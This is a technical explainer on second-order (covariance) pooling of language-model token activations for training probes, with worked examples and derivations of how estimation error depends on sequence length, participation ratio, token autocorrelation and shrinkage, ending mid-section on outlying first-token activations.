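# Estimating the covariance of token activations from short sequences

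## What second-order pooling computes from a sequence of token activations

Second-order pooling summarises a text's internal representation in a language model as a single matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates is active together. Here, the matrix is mainly used as the input to a probe, a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger model while keeping that model's weights fixed. For example, in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations behind a model's written reasoning to estimate whether its forecast would prove correct.

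A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of d numbers, called the token activation or hidden state, where d is often several thousand. At one layer, a text of T tokens gives a T by d matrix X whose rows are the token activations. Because texts differ in length and the label usually belongs to the text as a whole, the probe needs a rule, called pooling, that turns X into something of fixed size.

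### Mean pooling, the second moment and the centred covariance

Mean pooling averages the rows of X into one vector m of d numbers. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares mean pooling with last-token pooling, which uses only the final activation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) adds max pooling, which scores every token and takes the highest score.

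A linear probe on the mean m computes w'm + b, where w is a vector of d learned weights, b is a constant and the prime marks a transpose. Averaging is linear, so w'm equals the average of the tokens' linear scores w'xₜ, where xₜ is the activation of token t.

The second moment replaces the average activation with the average outer product of the activations with themselves:

S = X'X/T = (1/T) Σₜ xₜxₜ'

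The outer product xₜxₜ' is the d by d table of all products of two coordinates of xₜ, so entry (i, j) of S is the average over tokens of coordinate i times coordinate j. The centred covariance C is computed the same way after subtracting m from every activation, and it equals S − mm'.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Take three tokens and two coordinates, with activations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). The mean is (1, 1). Writing a matrix row by row with a semicolon between the rows, the three outer products are [4, 0; 0, 0], [0, 0; 0, 1] and [1, 2; 2, 4]. They add up to [5, 2; 2, 5], and dividing by three gives

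S = [5/3, 2/3; 2/3, 5/3].

The outer product of the mean with itself is [1, 1; 1, 1], so

C = [2/3, −1/3; −1/3, 2/3].

Subtracting the means changes the off-diagonal entry from positive to negative. The average product of the two coordinates is positive because both are positive on the third token, but relative to their own averages they tend to move in opposite directions. "Covariance" can refer to the matrix with or without the means subtracted, so readers should check which one a paper computes.

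The name can also cause confusion because a similar term refers to a different matrix. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) defines a "token covariance map" to study how tokens relate to each other. That map is T by T, with one row and one column per token. Second-order pooling produces a d by d matrix, with one row and one column per coordinate, so its size does not depend on the length of the text.

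### What the mean loses

The usual argument for second-order pooling is that some features matter only in combination. *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (Dooms, Wang and Pearce, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example from genomics, where models read DNA or RNA sequences much as language models read text. Many proteins bind to an RNA strand only if a certain sequence motif sits exactly in an unpaired loop. Suppose that one coordinate of the activation detects the motif and another detects the loop. The protein can bind to a strand where both coordinates fire on the same token, but not to one where they fire on different tokens.

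Three tokens are enough to put numbers on this:

| | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (1, 1), (0, 0), (0, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) |
| Mean | (1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3) |
| Diagonal entries of S | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| Off-diagonal entry of S | 1/3 | 0 |
| Off-diagonal entry of C | 2/9 | −1/9 |

These two sequences have the same mean, so no probe on the mean can separate them. The off-diagonal entry of the second moment can, because it differs by 1/3 between them. Centring subtracts 1/9 from this entry for each sequence, so the difference remains 1/3.

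The example assumes that the model has not already computed the combination. If some direction in the activation already represented "motif inside a loop", that direction would survive averaging, and a linear probe on the mean could read it. Goodfire's partial answer is that even when the model encodes a signal such as "feature disrupted", the average no longer shows which motif or loop the signal was about. That seems right for sequences with several motifs and loops, but the argument is weaker when a single flag determines the label. How much information the mean loses therefore depends on the model and task.

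*Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) defines a score for text encoders, which turn a text into one vector for search and comparison. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the token activations of two texts have similar means but different centred covariances. The paper averages it over 499,500 pairs drawn from 1,000 Wikipedia texts. BERT without further tuning scored 0.396. GTE-base, which is BERT with contrastive fine-tuning (training that pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart), scored 0.018. Seven of the eight fine-tuned encoders scored lower than the models they came from. The exception was all-MiniLM-L12-v2, whose score rose from 0.242 to 0.313.

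Hara and colleagues attribute the low scores to concentration, meaning that after fine-tuning the token activations within a text lie close to their mean. C is then nearly zero and S is nearly mm', so second-order pooling adds little. It is unclear how far this applies to probes. Contrastive training optimises the pooled mean directly, which encourages the encoder to put all the useful information there, while next-token prediction does not. But Hara and colleagues studied only text embeddings, and BERT's score is only weak evidence about the layers of a generative model.

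### A linear probe on the second moment is a quadratic score per token

A linear probe on S has one weight for each entry of the matrix. Collect the weights in a d by d matrix A. The probe multiplies A and S entry by entry and adds up the products, an operation known as the Frobenius inner product, which equals the trace of A'S. Substituting the definition of S gives

trace(A'S) = (1/T) Σₜ trace(A'xₜxₜ') = (1/T) Σₜ xₜ'Axₜ

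The last step holds because the trace of A'xₜxₜ' is the scalar xₜ'A'xₜ, which equals its transpose, xₜ'Axₜ. So the probe scores each token with xₜ'Axₜ and averages the scores. It differs from a linear probe on the mean only in that the score is quadratic instead of linear.

In the motif example, the weights A = [0, 1/2; 1/2, 0] make x'Ax the product of the two coordinates. The token on which both features fire scores 1 and every other token scores 0, so the two sequences have average scores of 1/3 and 0. For the earlier activations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), the same weights give token scores of 0, 0 and 2. Their average is 2/3, which is the off-diagonal entry of S.

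Only the symmetric part of A affects the score, so we can assume A is symmetric. A then has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and x'Ax is the sum of the squared projections of x onto them, each weighted by the corresponding eigenvalue. Activity along an eigenvector raises the score if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if negative. The sign of the projection doesn't matter because the projection is squared.

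The score of a text is exactly the sum of its tokens' contributions, so a researcher can look up which tokens raised it. In a text of T tokens, a single token on which two features are both active still has a weight of only 1/T, so a rare event in a long text is diluted about as much as it would be under mean pooling. Because the score is quadratic, a token whose activation is ten times as long as another's in the same direction counts a hundred times as much.

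Centring changes the score in a simple way. Since C = S − mm',

trace(A'C) = (1/T) Σₜ xₜ'Axₜ − m'Am

The probe on the centred covariance computes the same average, then subtracts the same quadratic form evaluated at the mean m. In the three-token case this gives 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, as before. After the subtraction, the result no longer separates into one independent contribution per token, because m depends on all the tokens and changing one alters what the others appear to contribute.

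In *Compact Bilinear Pooling*, Gao, Beijbom and colleagues (2015) compare two images by taking the inner product of their second-order features, where each image's feature is the unnormalised sum of the outer products of its local vectors with themselves. They show that this inner product equals the sum, over all pairs of one local vector from each image, of the pair's squared inner product. A linear classifier on second-order features therefore has the power of a classifier with a second-degree polynomial kernel, which compares vectors through the squares of their inner products. The same identity holds for the token activations of two texts, with the sum over pairs divided by both lengths.

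### What the matrix keeps and what it drops

Goodfire explains the loss of information through the singular value decomposition, which writes X as UDV'. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, the diagonal matrix D holds the strength of each direction, and U holds how much each token draws on each direction. Because U'U is the identity, U cancels in the product X'X, leaving S = VD²V'/T. S therefore keeps the directions that the tokens span and their strengths, but loses how much each token draws on each direction and the order of the tokens.

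S is also largely independent of the text's length, since duplicating every activation leaves it unchanged. Tuzel, Porikli and Meer (2006), in *Region Covariance*, made the same observation about image regions, whose covariance does not depend on the order of the points. They considered this an advantage because it makes the summary less sensitive to scale and rotation. The loss of order is less serious for text than it sounds. As Sarfati and colleagues point out, each activation already contains information from the tokens before it, so shuffling the rows of X after the model has run is much less disruptive than shuffling the words beforehand. Anyone who needs position explicitly can append it to the activations, as Carreira, Caseiro and colleagues did with the location of each image patch inside its region in *Semantic Segmentation with Second-Order Pooling* (2012).

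Second-order pooling also loses the sign of each activation, because xx' is the same for x and −x. For example, a text whose tokens all have the activation (1, 0) has the same second moment as a text whose tokens all have (−1, 0), although their means are opposite and a linear probe on the mean can easily tell them apart. The second moment is therefore not a strict improvement on the mean, since each contains information that the other lacks. The centred covariance contains even less information about the mean, because adding the same vector to every activation leaves it unchanged. Tuzel and colleagues accepted this loss because, they argued, regions that differ only in their means almost never occur in real images, but the same may not be true of hidden states.

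An easy remedy is to append a constant 1 to every activation before computing the second moment, so that the last column of the enlarged matrix contains the mean. Including m as extra features alongside the entries of S has the same effect.

### Origins in vision and document comparison

Second-order pooling comes from computer vision and predates language-model probes. Tuzel and colleagues described a patch of an image by the centred covariance of simple measurements at its pixels, such as colour and the strength of brightness changes. Carreira and colleagues averaged the outer products of SIFT descriptors, which are vectors that summarise the pattern in a small part of an image, without centring them. They did this so that linear classifiers could use the result after some rescaling. Lin and colleagues then brought the idea into neural networks. According to Gao and colleagues, Lin's group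 replaced the last fully connected layers of an image network with a sum of outer products and called this bilinear pooling.

Second-order pooling developed similarly for text. Lagus, Loppi and Klami, in *Second-order Document Similarity Metrics for Transformers*, credit Torki (2018) with describing a document by the covariance of its word vectors combined with their mean. Those vectors were static, meaning that a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Lagus and colleagues extended the approach to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They noted that it was not obvious in advance that this would work, because a transformer already mixes information about the document into each token, and fine-tuning might let the mean capture the rest.

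The covariance probes of 2026 start with Dooms, Wang and Pearce, who used a learned projection to reduce each activation of a genomic model to fewer dimensions, then pooled the projected activations by their uncentred second moment. They acknowledge that "second-order pooling" would be a more accurate name, and report that subtracting the mean did not help. Goodfire also built probes on a genomic model for EVEE, its work with the Mayo Clinic on predicting the effects of genetic variants. *A Frozen Plant DNA Language Model for Computational Prioritization and Functional Annotation* adapts the EVEE covariance probe to variants in melons. Sarfati and colleagues applied the design to language models.

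### Few tokens and many entries

Early vision work had many vectors with few coordinates. For texture recognition, Tuzel and colleagues used five measurements per pixel and regions of at least 16 by 16 pixels, so even the smallest region gave 256 vectors for estimating a matrix with 15 distinct entries. Bilinear networks typically have fewer vectors than coordinates. Gao and colleagues give a 13 by 13 grid of positions as typical, which is 169 vectors with 512 coordinates each. The problem is much worse for a short text in a language model, for two separate reasons.

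Short sequences limit the rank of S and C, which is the number of independent directions in which each matrix is nonzero. Each outer product xₜxₜ' has rank at most one, so S has rank at most T, and C has rank at most T − 1 because the centred activations sum to zero. With 50 tokens and a width of 4,096, S is exactly zero along at least 4,046 perpendicular directions. These zeros result from having too few tokens, and the model may still use those directions in other texts of the same kind.

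Second-order pooling can produce far more features than there are numbers in its input. A symmetric d by d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, which comes to 8,390,656 at a width of 4,096. A sequence of 50 activations of that width contains 204,800 numbers, so pooling makes the input about 41 times larger, whereas Tuzel and colleagues used it to reduce 1,280 numbers to 15. A linear probe needs a weight for each entry, and labelled texts are scarce by comparison. Sarfati and colleagues, for example, used 11,835 labelled outputs to train each of their probes on the GLM language models.

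## What T tokens can and cannot determine about a covariance matrix

The second moment S is exact for the tokens it was computed from, but only an estimate for the distribution that produced them. With few tokens, the estimation error can be larger than the matrix itself. How much this error matters depends on what the probe is meant to predict.

### Describing a text or estimating its source

Most covariance probes use S to describe the observed activations. Sarfati and colleagues apply a pooling formula to the activations of one text, without treating the result as an estimate of an unknown quantity. Hara and colleagues treat the activations of a text as a complete distribution that gives every observed token equal weight, so its mean and covariance are exact.

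Estimating the covariance matters when the label describes the source of a text rather than the text itself. Sarfati and colleagues trained their GLM probes on three completions for each of 3,945 questions, and labeled each completion by whether its forecast was correct. If the label had been the question's difficulty, the three completions would have been samples from the same source, and the differences between their second moments would have been noise. The same would be true of a probe for a text's author.

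Estimation error can also affect a probe used only to describe texts. Shorter texts give noisier matrices, so a probe trained on long texts may do worse on short ones. Anyone who interprets an eigenvector of S as a direction the model generally uses makes a claim about more than the observed tokens.

Let Ω be the true second moment, the average of xx' over the whole distribution of token activations. Except where noted, the calculations below assume that the activations are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so Ω is also the true covariance. Activations in real texts are correlated across tokens, which usually makes the estimation error larger than these formulas give.

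### Rank and free numbers

Recall that S has rank at most T and C has rank at most T − 1. One identity shows along which directions S is zero. For any direction v,

v'Sv = |Xv|²/T

This is zero exactly when v is perpendicular to all T activations, so S has rank exactly T if the activations are linearly independent. With a single token, C is the zero matrix. *Intention Collapse* (2026) applies the centred bound to a covariance computed over N examples, and points out that this bound limits any estimate of dimension based on the eigenvalues.

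Low rank also means the entries of S can't vary independently. With one token (a, b), S = [a², ab; ab, b²]. This matrix has three distinct entries but only two free numbers, because the square of the off-diagonal entry must equal the product of the diagonal entries.

For T tokens, with T no larger than d, start from the Td numbers in X. Multiplying X on the left by a T by T orthogonal matrix Q doesn't change X'X, because Q'Q is the identity. Choosing Q takes T(T − 1)/2 free numbers, and S loses exactly these. That leaves Td − T(T − 1)/2, which agrees with the formula for symmetric matrices of fixed rank in *Asymptotic Escape of Spurious Critical Points on the Low-rank Matrix Manifold* (2021). For 50 tokens of width 4,096, the counts are:

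| | Count |
|---|---|
| Distinct entries of a symmetric d by d matrix | 8,390,656 |
| Numbers in X | 204,800 |
| Free numbers in S, at rank 50 | 203,575 |
| Free numbers in C, at rank 49 | 199,528 |

S therefore describes X almost completely, losing only 1,225 of its 204,800 numbers. But every distinct entry of the true covariance could be a free parameter, and there are far more of these entries than there are numbers in X. No method can recover them all from 50 tokens without further assumptions.

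### The error of the whole matrix

One way to measure the error is the squared Frobenius norm of S − Ω, which is the sum of the squared errors of all the entries. S is the average of T independent matrices xₜxₜ', each with mean Ω, so its expected squared error is 1/T times that of a single one:

E‖S − Ω‖² = (E‖xx'‖² − ‖Ω‖²)/T

The squared norm of xx' is |x|⁴. To find its average, write x in the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of Ω, whose eigenvalues are λᵢ. Then |x|² is the sum of λᵢzᵢ², where the zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Each zᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so |x|² has mean tr(Ω) and variance 2tr(Ω²), where tr is the trace. The average of |x|⁴ is the variance plus the squared mean, or (tr Ω)² + 2tr(Ω²). Since ‖Ω‖² = tr(Ω²),

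E‖S − Ω‖² = [(tr Ω)² + tr(Ω²)]/T

Dividing by ‖Ω‖² gives

relative squared error = (PR + 1)/T, where PR = (tr Ω)²/tr(Ω²)

The participation ratio (PR) is a soft count of the directions that carry most of the variance. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR equals k. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes PR.

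The width d affects the relative squared error only through the participation ratio (PR). If the covariance is isotropic, meaning that every direction has the same variance, the PR is 4,096 and the error with 50 tokens is 4,097/50, or about 82. With a PR of 20, the error is 21/50 = 0.42. Using the zero matrix as the estimate would give an error of 1, so S is more accurate than the zero matrix only when T is greater than PR + 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 210 tokens at a PR of 20, and 40,970 in the isotropic case.

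A large mean can make S look much more accurate than this. Suppose the tokens vary isotropically with variance 1 around a mean whose squared length is 4,096, equal to their total variance. The relative squared error is then about 0.06 instead of 82. The tokens' variation around the mean is just as hard to estimate as before, and the relative error is smaller only because the outer product of the mean with itself dominates the true matrix. For an uncentred probe, a small relative error may therefore reflect little more than a well-estimated mean.

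### How many directions hidden states use

The participation ratio of hidden states probably differs widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted the principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, needed to explain a given share of the variance. In some models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two components were enough to explain 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers. Models whose activations grow gradually across layers, such as Llama-3-8B, needed hundreds of components at every depth.

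Effective rank also varies between layers. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* defines it as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to one. Across 19,880 combinations of prompt and model, the effective rank of the centred token map rose by an average of 23.2 from its minimum to the final layer, compared with 7.56 without centring. C has the same effective rank as the centred token map because their nonzero eigenvalues are the same up to a constant factor.

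A covariance with a low participation ratio can still be hard to estimate. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) attributes much of the compression in middle layers to massive activations on the token that marks the beginning of the text. If one activation is 100 times as long as each of the other 49, it contributes 99.5% of the trace of S, and the matrix mostly describes that token. The Gaussian formula is then inaccurate. For independent tokens from any distribution, the relative squared error of S is (E|x|⁴/‖Ω‖² − 1)/T, and rare, very long activations make E|x|⁴ large.

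Measuring the participation ratio from few tokens is itself difficult, because sampling error inflates tr(S²), its denominator. Chun and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions,

1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/(true ratio) + 1/(number of samples)

The full formula has another term for unobserved coordinates, but it makes little difference in a language model, where researchers can observe every coordinate. With 50 tokens, a true ratio of 20 gives a measured ratio of about 14, while true ratios of 200 and 1,000 give about 40 and 48. A measured ratio in the forties is therefore compatible with a wide range of true ratios.

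Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out terms that use the same sample twice. For independent tokens with mean zero, the average of (xₛ'xₜ)² over pairs of different tokens has expectation tr(Ω²), and the average of |xₛ|²|xₜ|² has expectation (tr Ω)². The second average divided by the first estimates the participation ratio with little bias, even when S is a poor estimate of Ω.

A test of a centred version on Llama 3, at width 4,096, used the last-token activations of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the uncorrected estimate was much too low, although it preserved the general pattern across layers. The corrected estimate was far less sensitive to the number of sentences. The method needs independent samples, so this result for separate sentences doesn't carry over directly to the tokens of a single text.

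Measured ratios can also be too high. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages each token's representation over a limited number of contexts, which leaves noise spread roughly evenly over all d dimensions and pushes the ratio up towards d. The paper handles both biases by splitting the contexts in half and computing the ratio from the covariance between the halves.

### The error in the worst direction

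The Frobenius norm adds up errors over the whole matrix. The operator norm of S − Ω is the largest error in the variance along any single direction of unit length. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, prove that for independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero, the expected operator-norm error is, up to constant factors,

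‖Ω‖ × max(√(r/T), r/T)

Here ‖Ω‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Ω, and r can be taken as tr(Ω)/‖Ω‖. This ratio is also called the effective rank, although it differs from the entropy-based quantity above. It never exceeds the participation ratio.

As with the Frobenius error, the width d doesn't appear separately. Koltchinskii and Lounici prove an upper and a lower bound of the same form, so a better proof could improve only the constants. If Ω has 20 equal eigenvalues and the rest are zero, r is 20 and the formula gives an error of √(20/50), or 63%, of the largest eigenvalue. In the isotropic case r is 4,096, and the error is 82 times the largest eigenvalue. Both figures are only orders of magnitude because the theorem doesn't specify the constants.

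### What happens to the eigenvalues

These errors distort the eigenvalues of S. In the isotropic case, every eigenvalue of Ω is 1, but 4,046 of the eigenvalues of S are zero. The trace of S is still about 4,096, so the other 50 average about 82.

The spread of these 50 values is easiest to see from the T by T matrix XX'/T, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as S. Each activation has a squared length of about 4,096, so the diagonal entries are about 4,096/50 = 82. Independent activations are nearly perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions. Their inner products are typically about 64 in size, so the off-diagonal entries are about 64/50 = 1.3. The matrix is therefore close to 82 times the identity.

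The Marchenko–Pastur law makes this precise when d and T are both large. With γ = d/T and true eigenvalues all equal to 1, the nonzero sample eigenvalues lie approximately between (√γ − 1)² and (√γ + 1)². Here γ is 81.92, so the range is from about 65 to 101. Even with 409,600 tokens, or 100 per coordinate, the eigenvalues would spread from about 0.81 to 1.21. Shrinkage reduces this spread by averaging S with a simpler matrix.

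### When a strong direction is lost

The isotropic case has no special direction to find. The spiked covariance model adds one, with variance α along that direction and variance 1 along every direction orthogonal to it. We can then ask whether the leading eigenvector of S points along the high-variance direction.

Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, derives the answer in the limit where d and T grow together with a fixed ratio γ. If α is below 1 + √γ, the leading eigenvector of S becomes perpendicular to the true direction. If α is above it,

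largest sample eigenvalue → α(1 + γ/(α − 1))

squared overlap → (1 − γ/(α − 1)²)/(1 + γ/(α − 1))

The squared overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, so 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means that they are perpendicular. For 50 tokens of width 4,096, the threshold is about 10.05:

| True variance α | Largest eigenvalue of S | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | 0 |
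| 20 | 106 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 183 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 1,082 | 0.92 |

A direction with five times the variance of any other therefore has no visible effect on the leading eigenvalue. At 20 times, the eigenvalue barely stands out from the noise, and its eigenvector still points mostly in the wrong direction. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls this threshold the BBP phase transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) uses the same formulas to show that principal component analysis can fail even on Gaussian data.

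With finite d and T there is no exact threshold, but Nadler found that the leading eigenvector can still suddenly stop aligning with the true direction. This happens when the largest eigenvalue due to noise exceeds the one due to the signal. The leading eigenvector then comes from the noise and points in a random direction.

Short texts in wide models may be closer to a different limit, in which d grows much faster than T. According to *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (2013), recovery of a true eigenvector then depends on d/(Tλ), where λ is its eigenvalue. The sample eigenvector converges to the true one if this ratio goes to zero and completely fails to recover it if the ratio goes to infinity. In the table, the ratio is about 16 for a variance of 5 and about 0.08 for a variance of 1,000.

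Hidden states are unlikely to have equal background variance in all 4,096 directions, so these numbers are probably too pessimistic. If the background were spread equally over 200 directions and absent elsewhere, γ would be about 4 and the threshold would fall to about 3.

### The variance along one fixed direction

Things look very different for a direction w chosen before seeing the text. The sample variance along w is

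w'Sw = (1/T) Σₜ (w'xₜ)²

Each w'xₜ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance w'Ωw. Its square has mean w'Ωw and standard deviation √2 w'Ωw, so averaging T of these squares gives a relative standard error of √(2/T). With 50 tokens this is 0.2, whatever the width of the model.

S can be zero along 4,046 perpendicular directions and still give the correct variance on average along a direction chosen in advance, because such a direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to all 50 activations. In the isotropic case, on average 50/4,096 of its squared length lies in the space they span. The eigenvalues of S in that space average about 82, so the average variance estimate is 82 × 50/4,096, or about 1, which is the true variance.

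The error comes from choosing the direction after looking at the tokens. The leading eigenvector of S is the direction along which these particular tokens vary most. In the isotropic case, the sample variance along it is about 101, although the true variance is 1.

The entries of S behave similarly. If two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the standard error of their entry in S is √((1 + ρ²)/T), or about 0.14 for uncorrelated coordinates and 50 tokens. That error is tolerable in one entry, but S has 16.8 million entries with errors of about this size, while the true matrix has only 4,096 nonzero entries, so the relative squared error is 82.

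### Why a probe can still work

A linear probe uses only one number from the matrix, trace(AS). Its weights A are learned from other texts, so they don't depend on the new text. For Gaussian tokens, the variance of this score is 2tr(AΩAΩ)/T, which depends on the directions the probe uses and not on errors elsewhere in S.

Suppose that texts in one class have 50% more variance along w than texts in another. With 50 tokens per text, the estimated variance w'Sw is higher for a text from the first class than for a text from the second about 92% of the time. If the probe averages over ten uncorrelated directions of equal variance, the relative standard error of the score falls from 0.2 to about 0.06.

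Training also pools information across texts. If all texts in a class share the same Ω, averaging S over 1,000 texts of 50 tokens uses 50,000 tokens. In the isotropic case, this reduces the relative squared error from 82 for a single text to about 0.08. A probe can therefore learn which directions separate the classes even though a single text is too short to identify them. Real texts within a class differ, so the improvement will be smaller in practice.

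Small effects in single entries are harder to detect. If two coordinates have a correlation of 0.1 in one class and none in the other, the difference is too small to detect from that entry in a single 50-token text, where the standard error is 0.14. The probe then has to combine many such entries.

Irrelevant weights make the score noisier. For isotropic tokens of variance 1, the score's standard deviation is ‖A‖√(2/T), where ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm of the weights. Adding a random matrix of the same norm as the useful weights roughly doubles the score's variance without adding signal. The probe's performance therefore depends on how well the labelled texts determine A.

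### Too few labelled texts

The number of labelled texts, n, is a separate constraint from the number of tokens in each. At width 4,096, a linear probe on the full second moment has about 8.4 million weights, and fitting n numerical labels exactly means solving n linear equations in those weights. If the n second-moment matrices are linearly independent, a solution exists for any labels, including random ones. One solution is a weighted sum of the training matrices, A = Σᵢ αᵢSᵢ. The coefficients solve Kα = y, where y holds the labels and K is the n by n matrix with entries trace(SᵢSⱼ).

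Linear independence can fail, for example if two texts have identical activations. It also fails if all activations lie in a space of k dimensions and n exceeds k(k + 1)/2, the number of distinct entries in a symmetric k by k matrix. A fairly small k is enough to avoid this second failure. With k = 154 there are 11,935 distinct entries, slightly more than the 11,835 outputs on which Sarfati and colleagues trained each GLM probe. Their probes avoid the full matrix by first projecting the activations to fewer dimensions. A linear probe on the mean at width 4,096 has 4,097 parameters including the constant, so it couldn't fit arbitrary numerical labels for 11,835 outputs.

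A probe that can fit any labels may still be useful. Many weight matrices fit the training texts equally well, and a penalty on large weights may select one that also works on new texts. Perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the penalty has done this, so only accuracy on held-out texts can show whether the probe has learned anything.

Longer texts make each Sᵢ a better estimate and so reduce the noise in each score, but they add no equations for the weights. With 500 labelled texts, a probe on the full matrix could usually still fit any set of labels, even if every covariance were known exactly. With millions of labelled texts of five tokens each, the weights might be very well determined, but the estimate of each text's variance along a fixed direction would still have a relative standard error of about 63%.

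## Checking how far token activations depart from independent samples

The error formulas for S assume that the activations of a text's tokens are independent draws from one distribution. Real activations can break this assumption in several ways. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, one token's activation may have a far larger norm than the rest, all activations may share a large mean, and the distribution may change along the text. Checking for each of these before training a probe takes little compute.

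### Correlation between nearby tokens

The simplest model of correlated tokens is a first-order autoregressive model, in which each activation is r times the previous one plus fresh noise:

xₜ = r xₜ₋₁ + noise

The noise is scaled so that every token has mean zero and covariance Ω. Two activations s tokens apart then have correlation rˢ.

Bartz and Müller, in *Covariance shrinkage for autocorrelated data*, write the variance of entry (i, j) of S as

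Var(Sᵢⱼ) = (1/T)[Γ(0) + 2 Σₛ (1 − s/T) Γ(s)]

where Γ(s) is the covariance between the products of coordinates i and j at two tokens s apart, and s runs from 1 to T − 1. For independent tokens only Γ(0) remains. For Gaussian tokens the fourth moments reduce to products of covariances, which gives

Γ(s) = r²ˢ(ΩᵢᵢΩⱼⱼ + Ωᵢⱼ²) = r²ˢ Γ(0)

If the text is much longer than the range of the correlation, the factor 1 − s/T is close to 1 for every term that matters. The geometric series then turns the bracket into Γ(0)(1 + r²)/(1 − r²). Independent tokens would have the same variance if there were only

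effective sample size = T(1 − r²)/(1 + r²)

of them. At r = 0.8, 50 tokens count as 50 × 0.36/1.64, or about 11. Keeping the factor 1 − s/T gives 11.5, so the approximation is good enough here. For estimating the mean the corresponding formula is T(1 − r)/(1 + r), and the same 50 tokens count as fewer than 6.

With a participation ratio of 20, the relative squared error of S rises from 0.42 to about 1.9, which is larger than the error from using the zero matrix as the estimate. The relative standard error of the variance along a fixed direction rises from 0.2 to 0.43. The rank of S is still 50 because the noise gives each token a new direction, so the rank does not show how much independent information a text contains.

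No single r describes hidden states. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measures the average inner product c(s) between activations s tokens apart, after scaling them to mean zero and mean squared length 1. These correlations grow with layer depth in both natural language and synthetic data with a known hierarchy. The paper attributes this to deeper layers representing more abstract features, which stay the same over longer stretches of text. Removing persistent features from the activations lowered the correlations significantly, while removing a non-persistent feature left them largely unchanged.

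The curve c(s) also gives an effective sample size for the whole matrix. Summing the variance over all entries, for Gaussian tokens with a participation ratio well above 1, gives

effective sample size ≈ T/[1 + 2 Σₛ (1 − s/T) c(s)²]

A weak correlation that never fades can reduce the effective sample size as much as a strong one that fades quickly. If c(s) stays at 0.3 across a 50-token text, the effective sample size is about 9. It can be larger or smaller for an individual direction than for the matrix as a whole. A direction that tracks the topic probably has far fewer effective tokens than one that tracks punctuation, so a probe for a topic-like property may gain less from a long text than the number of tokens suggests.

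It is best to estimate c(s) from many texts, subtracting the training-set mean, because subtracting each text's own mean forces its deviations to sum to zero, which pushes the measured correlations down. But someone who wants the covariance within one text may treat its topic as part of that text's mean, in which case a constant topic shouldn't count as correlation.

No processing step can recover the effective sample size lost to correlation between tokens. It is better to keep every token and replace T with the effective sample size in any formula that uses it than to discard tokens. Keeping only every fifth token makes the remaining ones look more independent, but at r = 0.8 the ten that remain are equivalent to about 8 independent samples, compared with 11 for the full 50.

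### Covariance estimators that allow for correlation

Estimators that use the data to decide how much weight to give S go wrong if they ignore correlation between samples. Shrinkage replaces S with (1 − λ)S + λF, where F is a simpler target matrix. The best λ is the total variance of the entries of S divided by the expected squared distance between S and F. Ledoit and Wolf's standard formula estimates that variance as if the samples were independent. Bartz and Müller tested it on 250 simulated samples of 200 Gaussian variables. As the autocorrelation increased, the true variance of S rose, and so did the best λ, but the formula's λ fell.

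In *Sample Covariance Shrinkage for High Dimensional Dependent Data*, Sancetta corrects for this by also estimating the terms Γ(s), up to a chosen number of lags b. According to Bartz and Müller, his estimator converges to the right answer however fast the number of variables grows, provided that the correlation decays at a fixed rate, b and the number of samples both grow without limit, and b² grows more slowly than the number of samples.

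With few samples the estimator is biased downwards, because each lag term subtracts the square of the noisy entry Sᵢⱼ, so a lag with no real correlation contributes a negative amount on average. Bartz and Müller correct this by dividing by T − 1 − 2b + b(b + 1)/T instead of T. For 50 tokens and ten lags the corrected divisor is 31.2, so Sancetta's version, which divides by 50, underestimates the variance by about 38%. In Bartz and Müller's theory, the random error in the estimated total variance also shrinks as the participation ratio grows with the number of samples fixed, which helps with wide models. A text can therefore be long enough to estimate how unreliable S is but much too short to estimate Ω.

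Bartz and Müller also tested the correction on brain recordings from 80 people, using a classifier to predict which of two movements a person was imagining. With ten training trials, the corrected estimator beat standard shrinkage for more than three quarters of the subjects and did about as well as choosing λ by cross-validation. With more trials, cross-validation did better. Bartz and Müller conclude that squared error in the covariance is a poor proxy for classification accuracy in this setting, and I see no reason to expect probes to be different.

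*Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples* (2021) adjusts each eigenvalue separately. In a simulation with exponentially decaying correlation, a formula using a fitted decay rate reached an error ratio of 12%, compared with 53% for a standard formula that ignores correlation. Choosing the eigenvalues by cross-validation also reached 12%, without the fitted decay model. The paper reports results on simulations and brain signals but does not test whether the gains carry over to hidden states.

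### Outlying tokens at the start of a text

Each token's activation adds its squared norm, divided by T, to the trace of S. In many language models, the first token's activation has such a large norm that it accounts for most of the trace.
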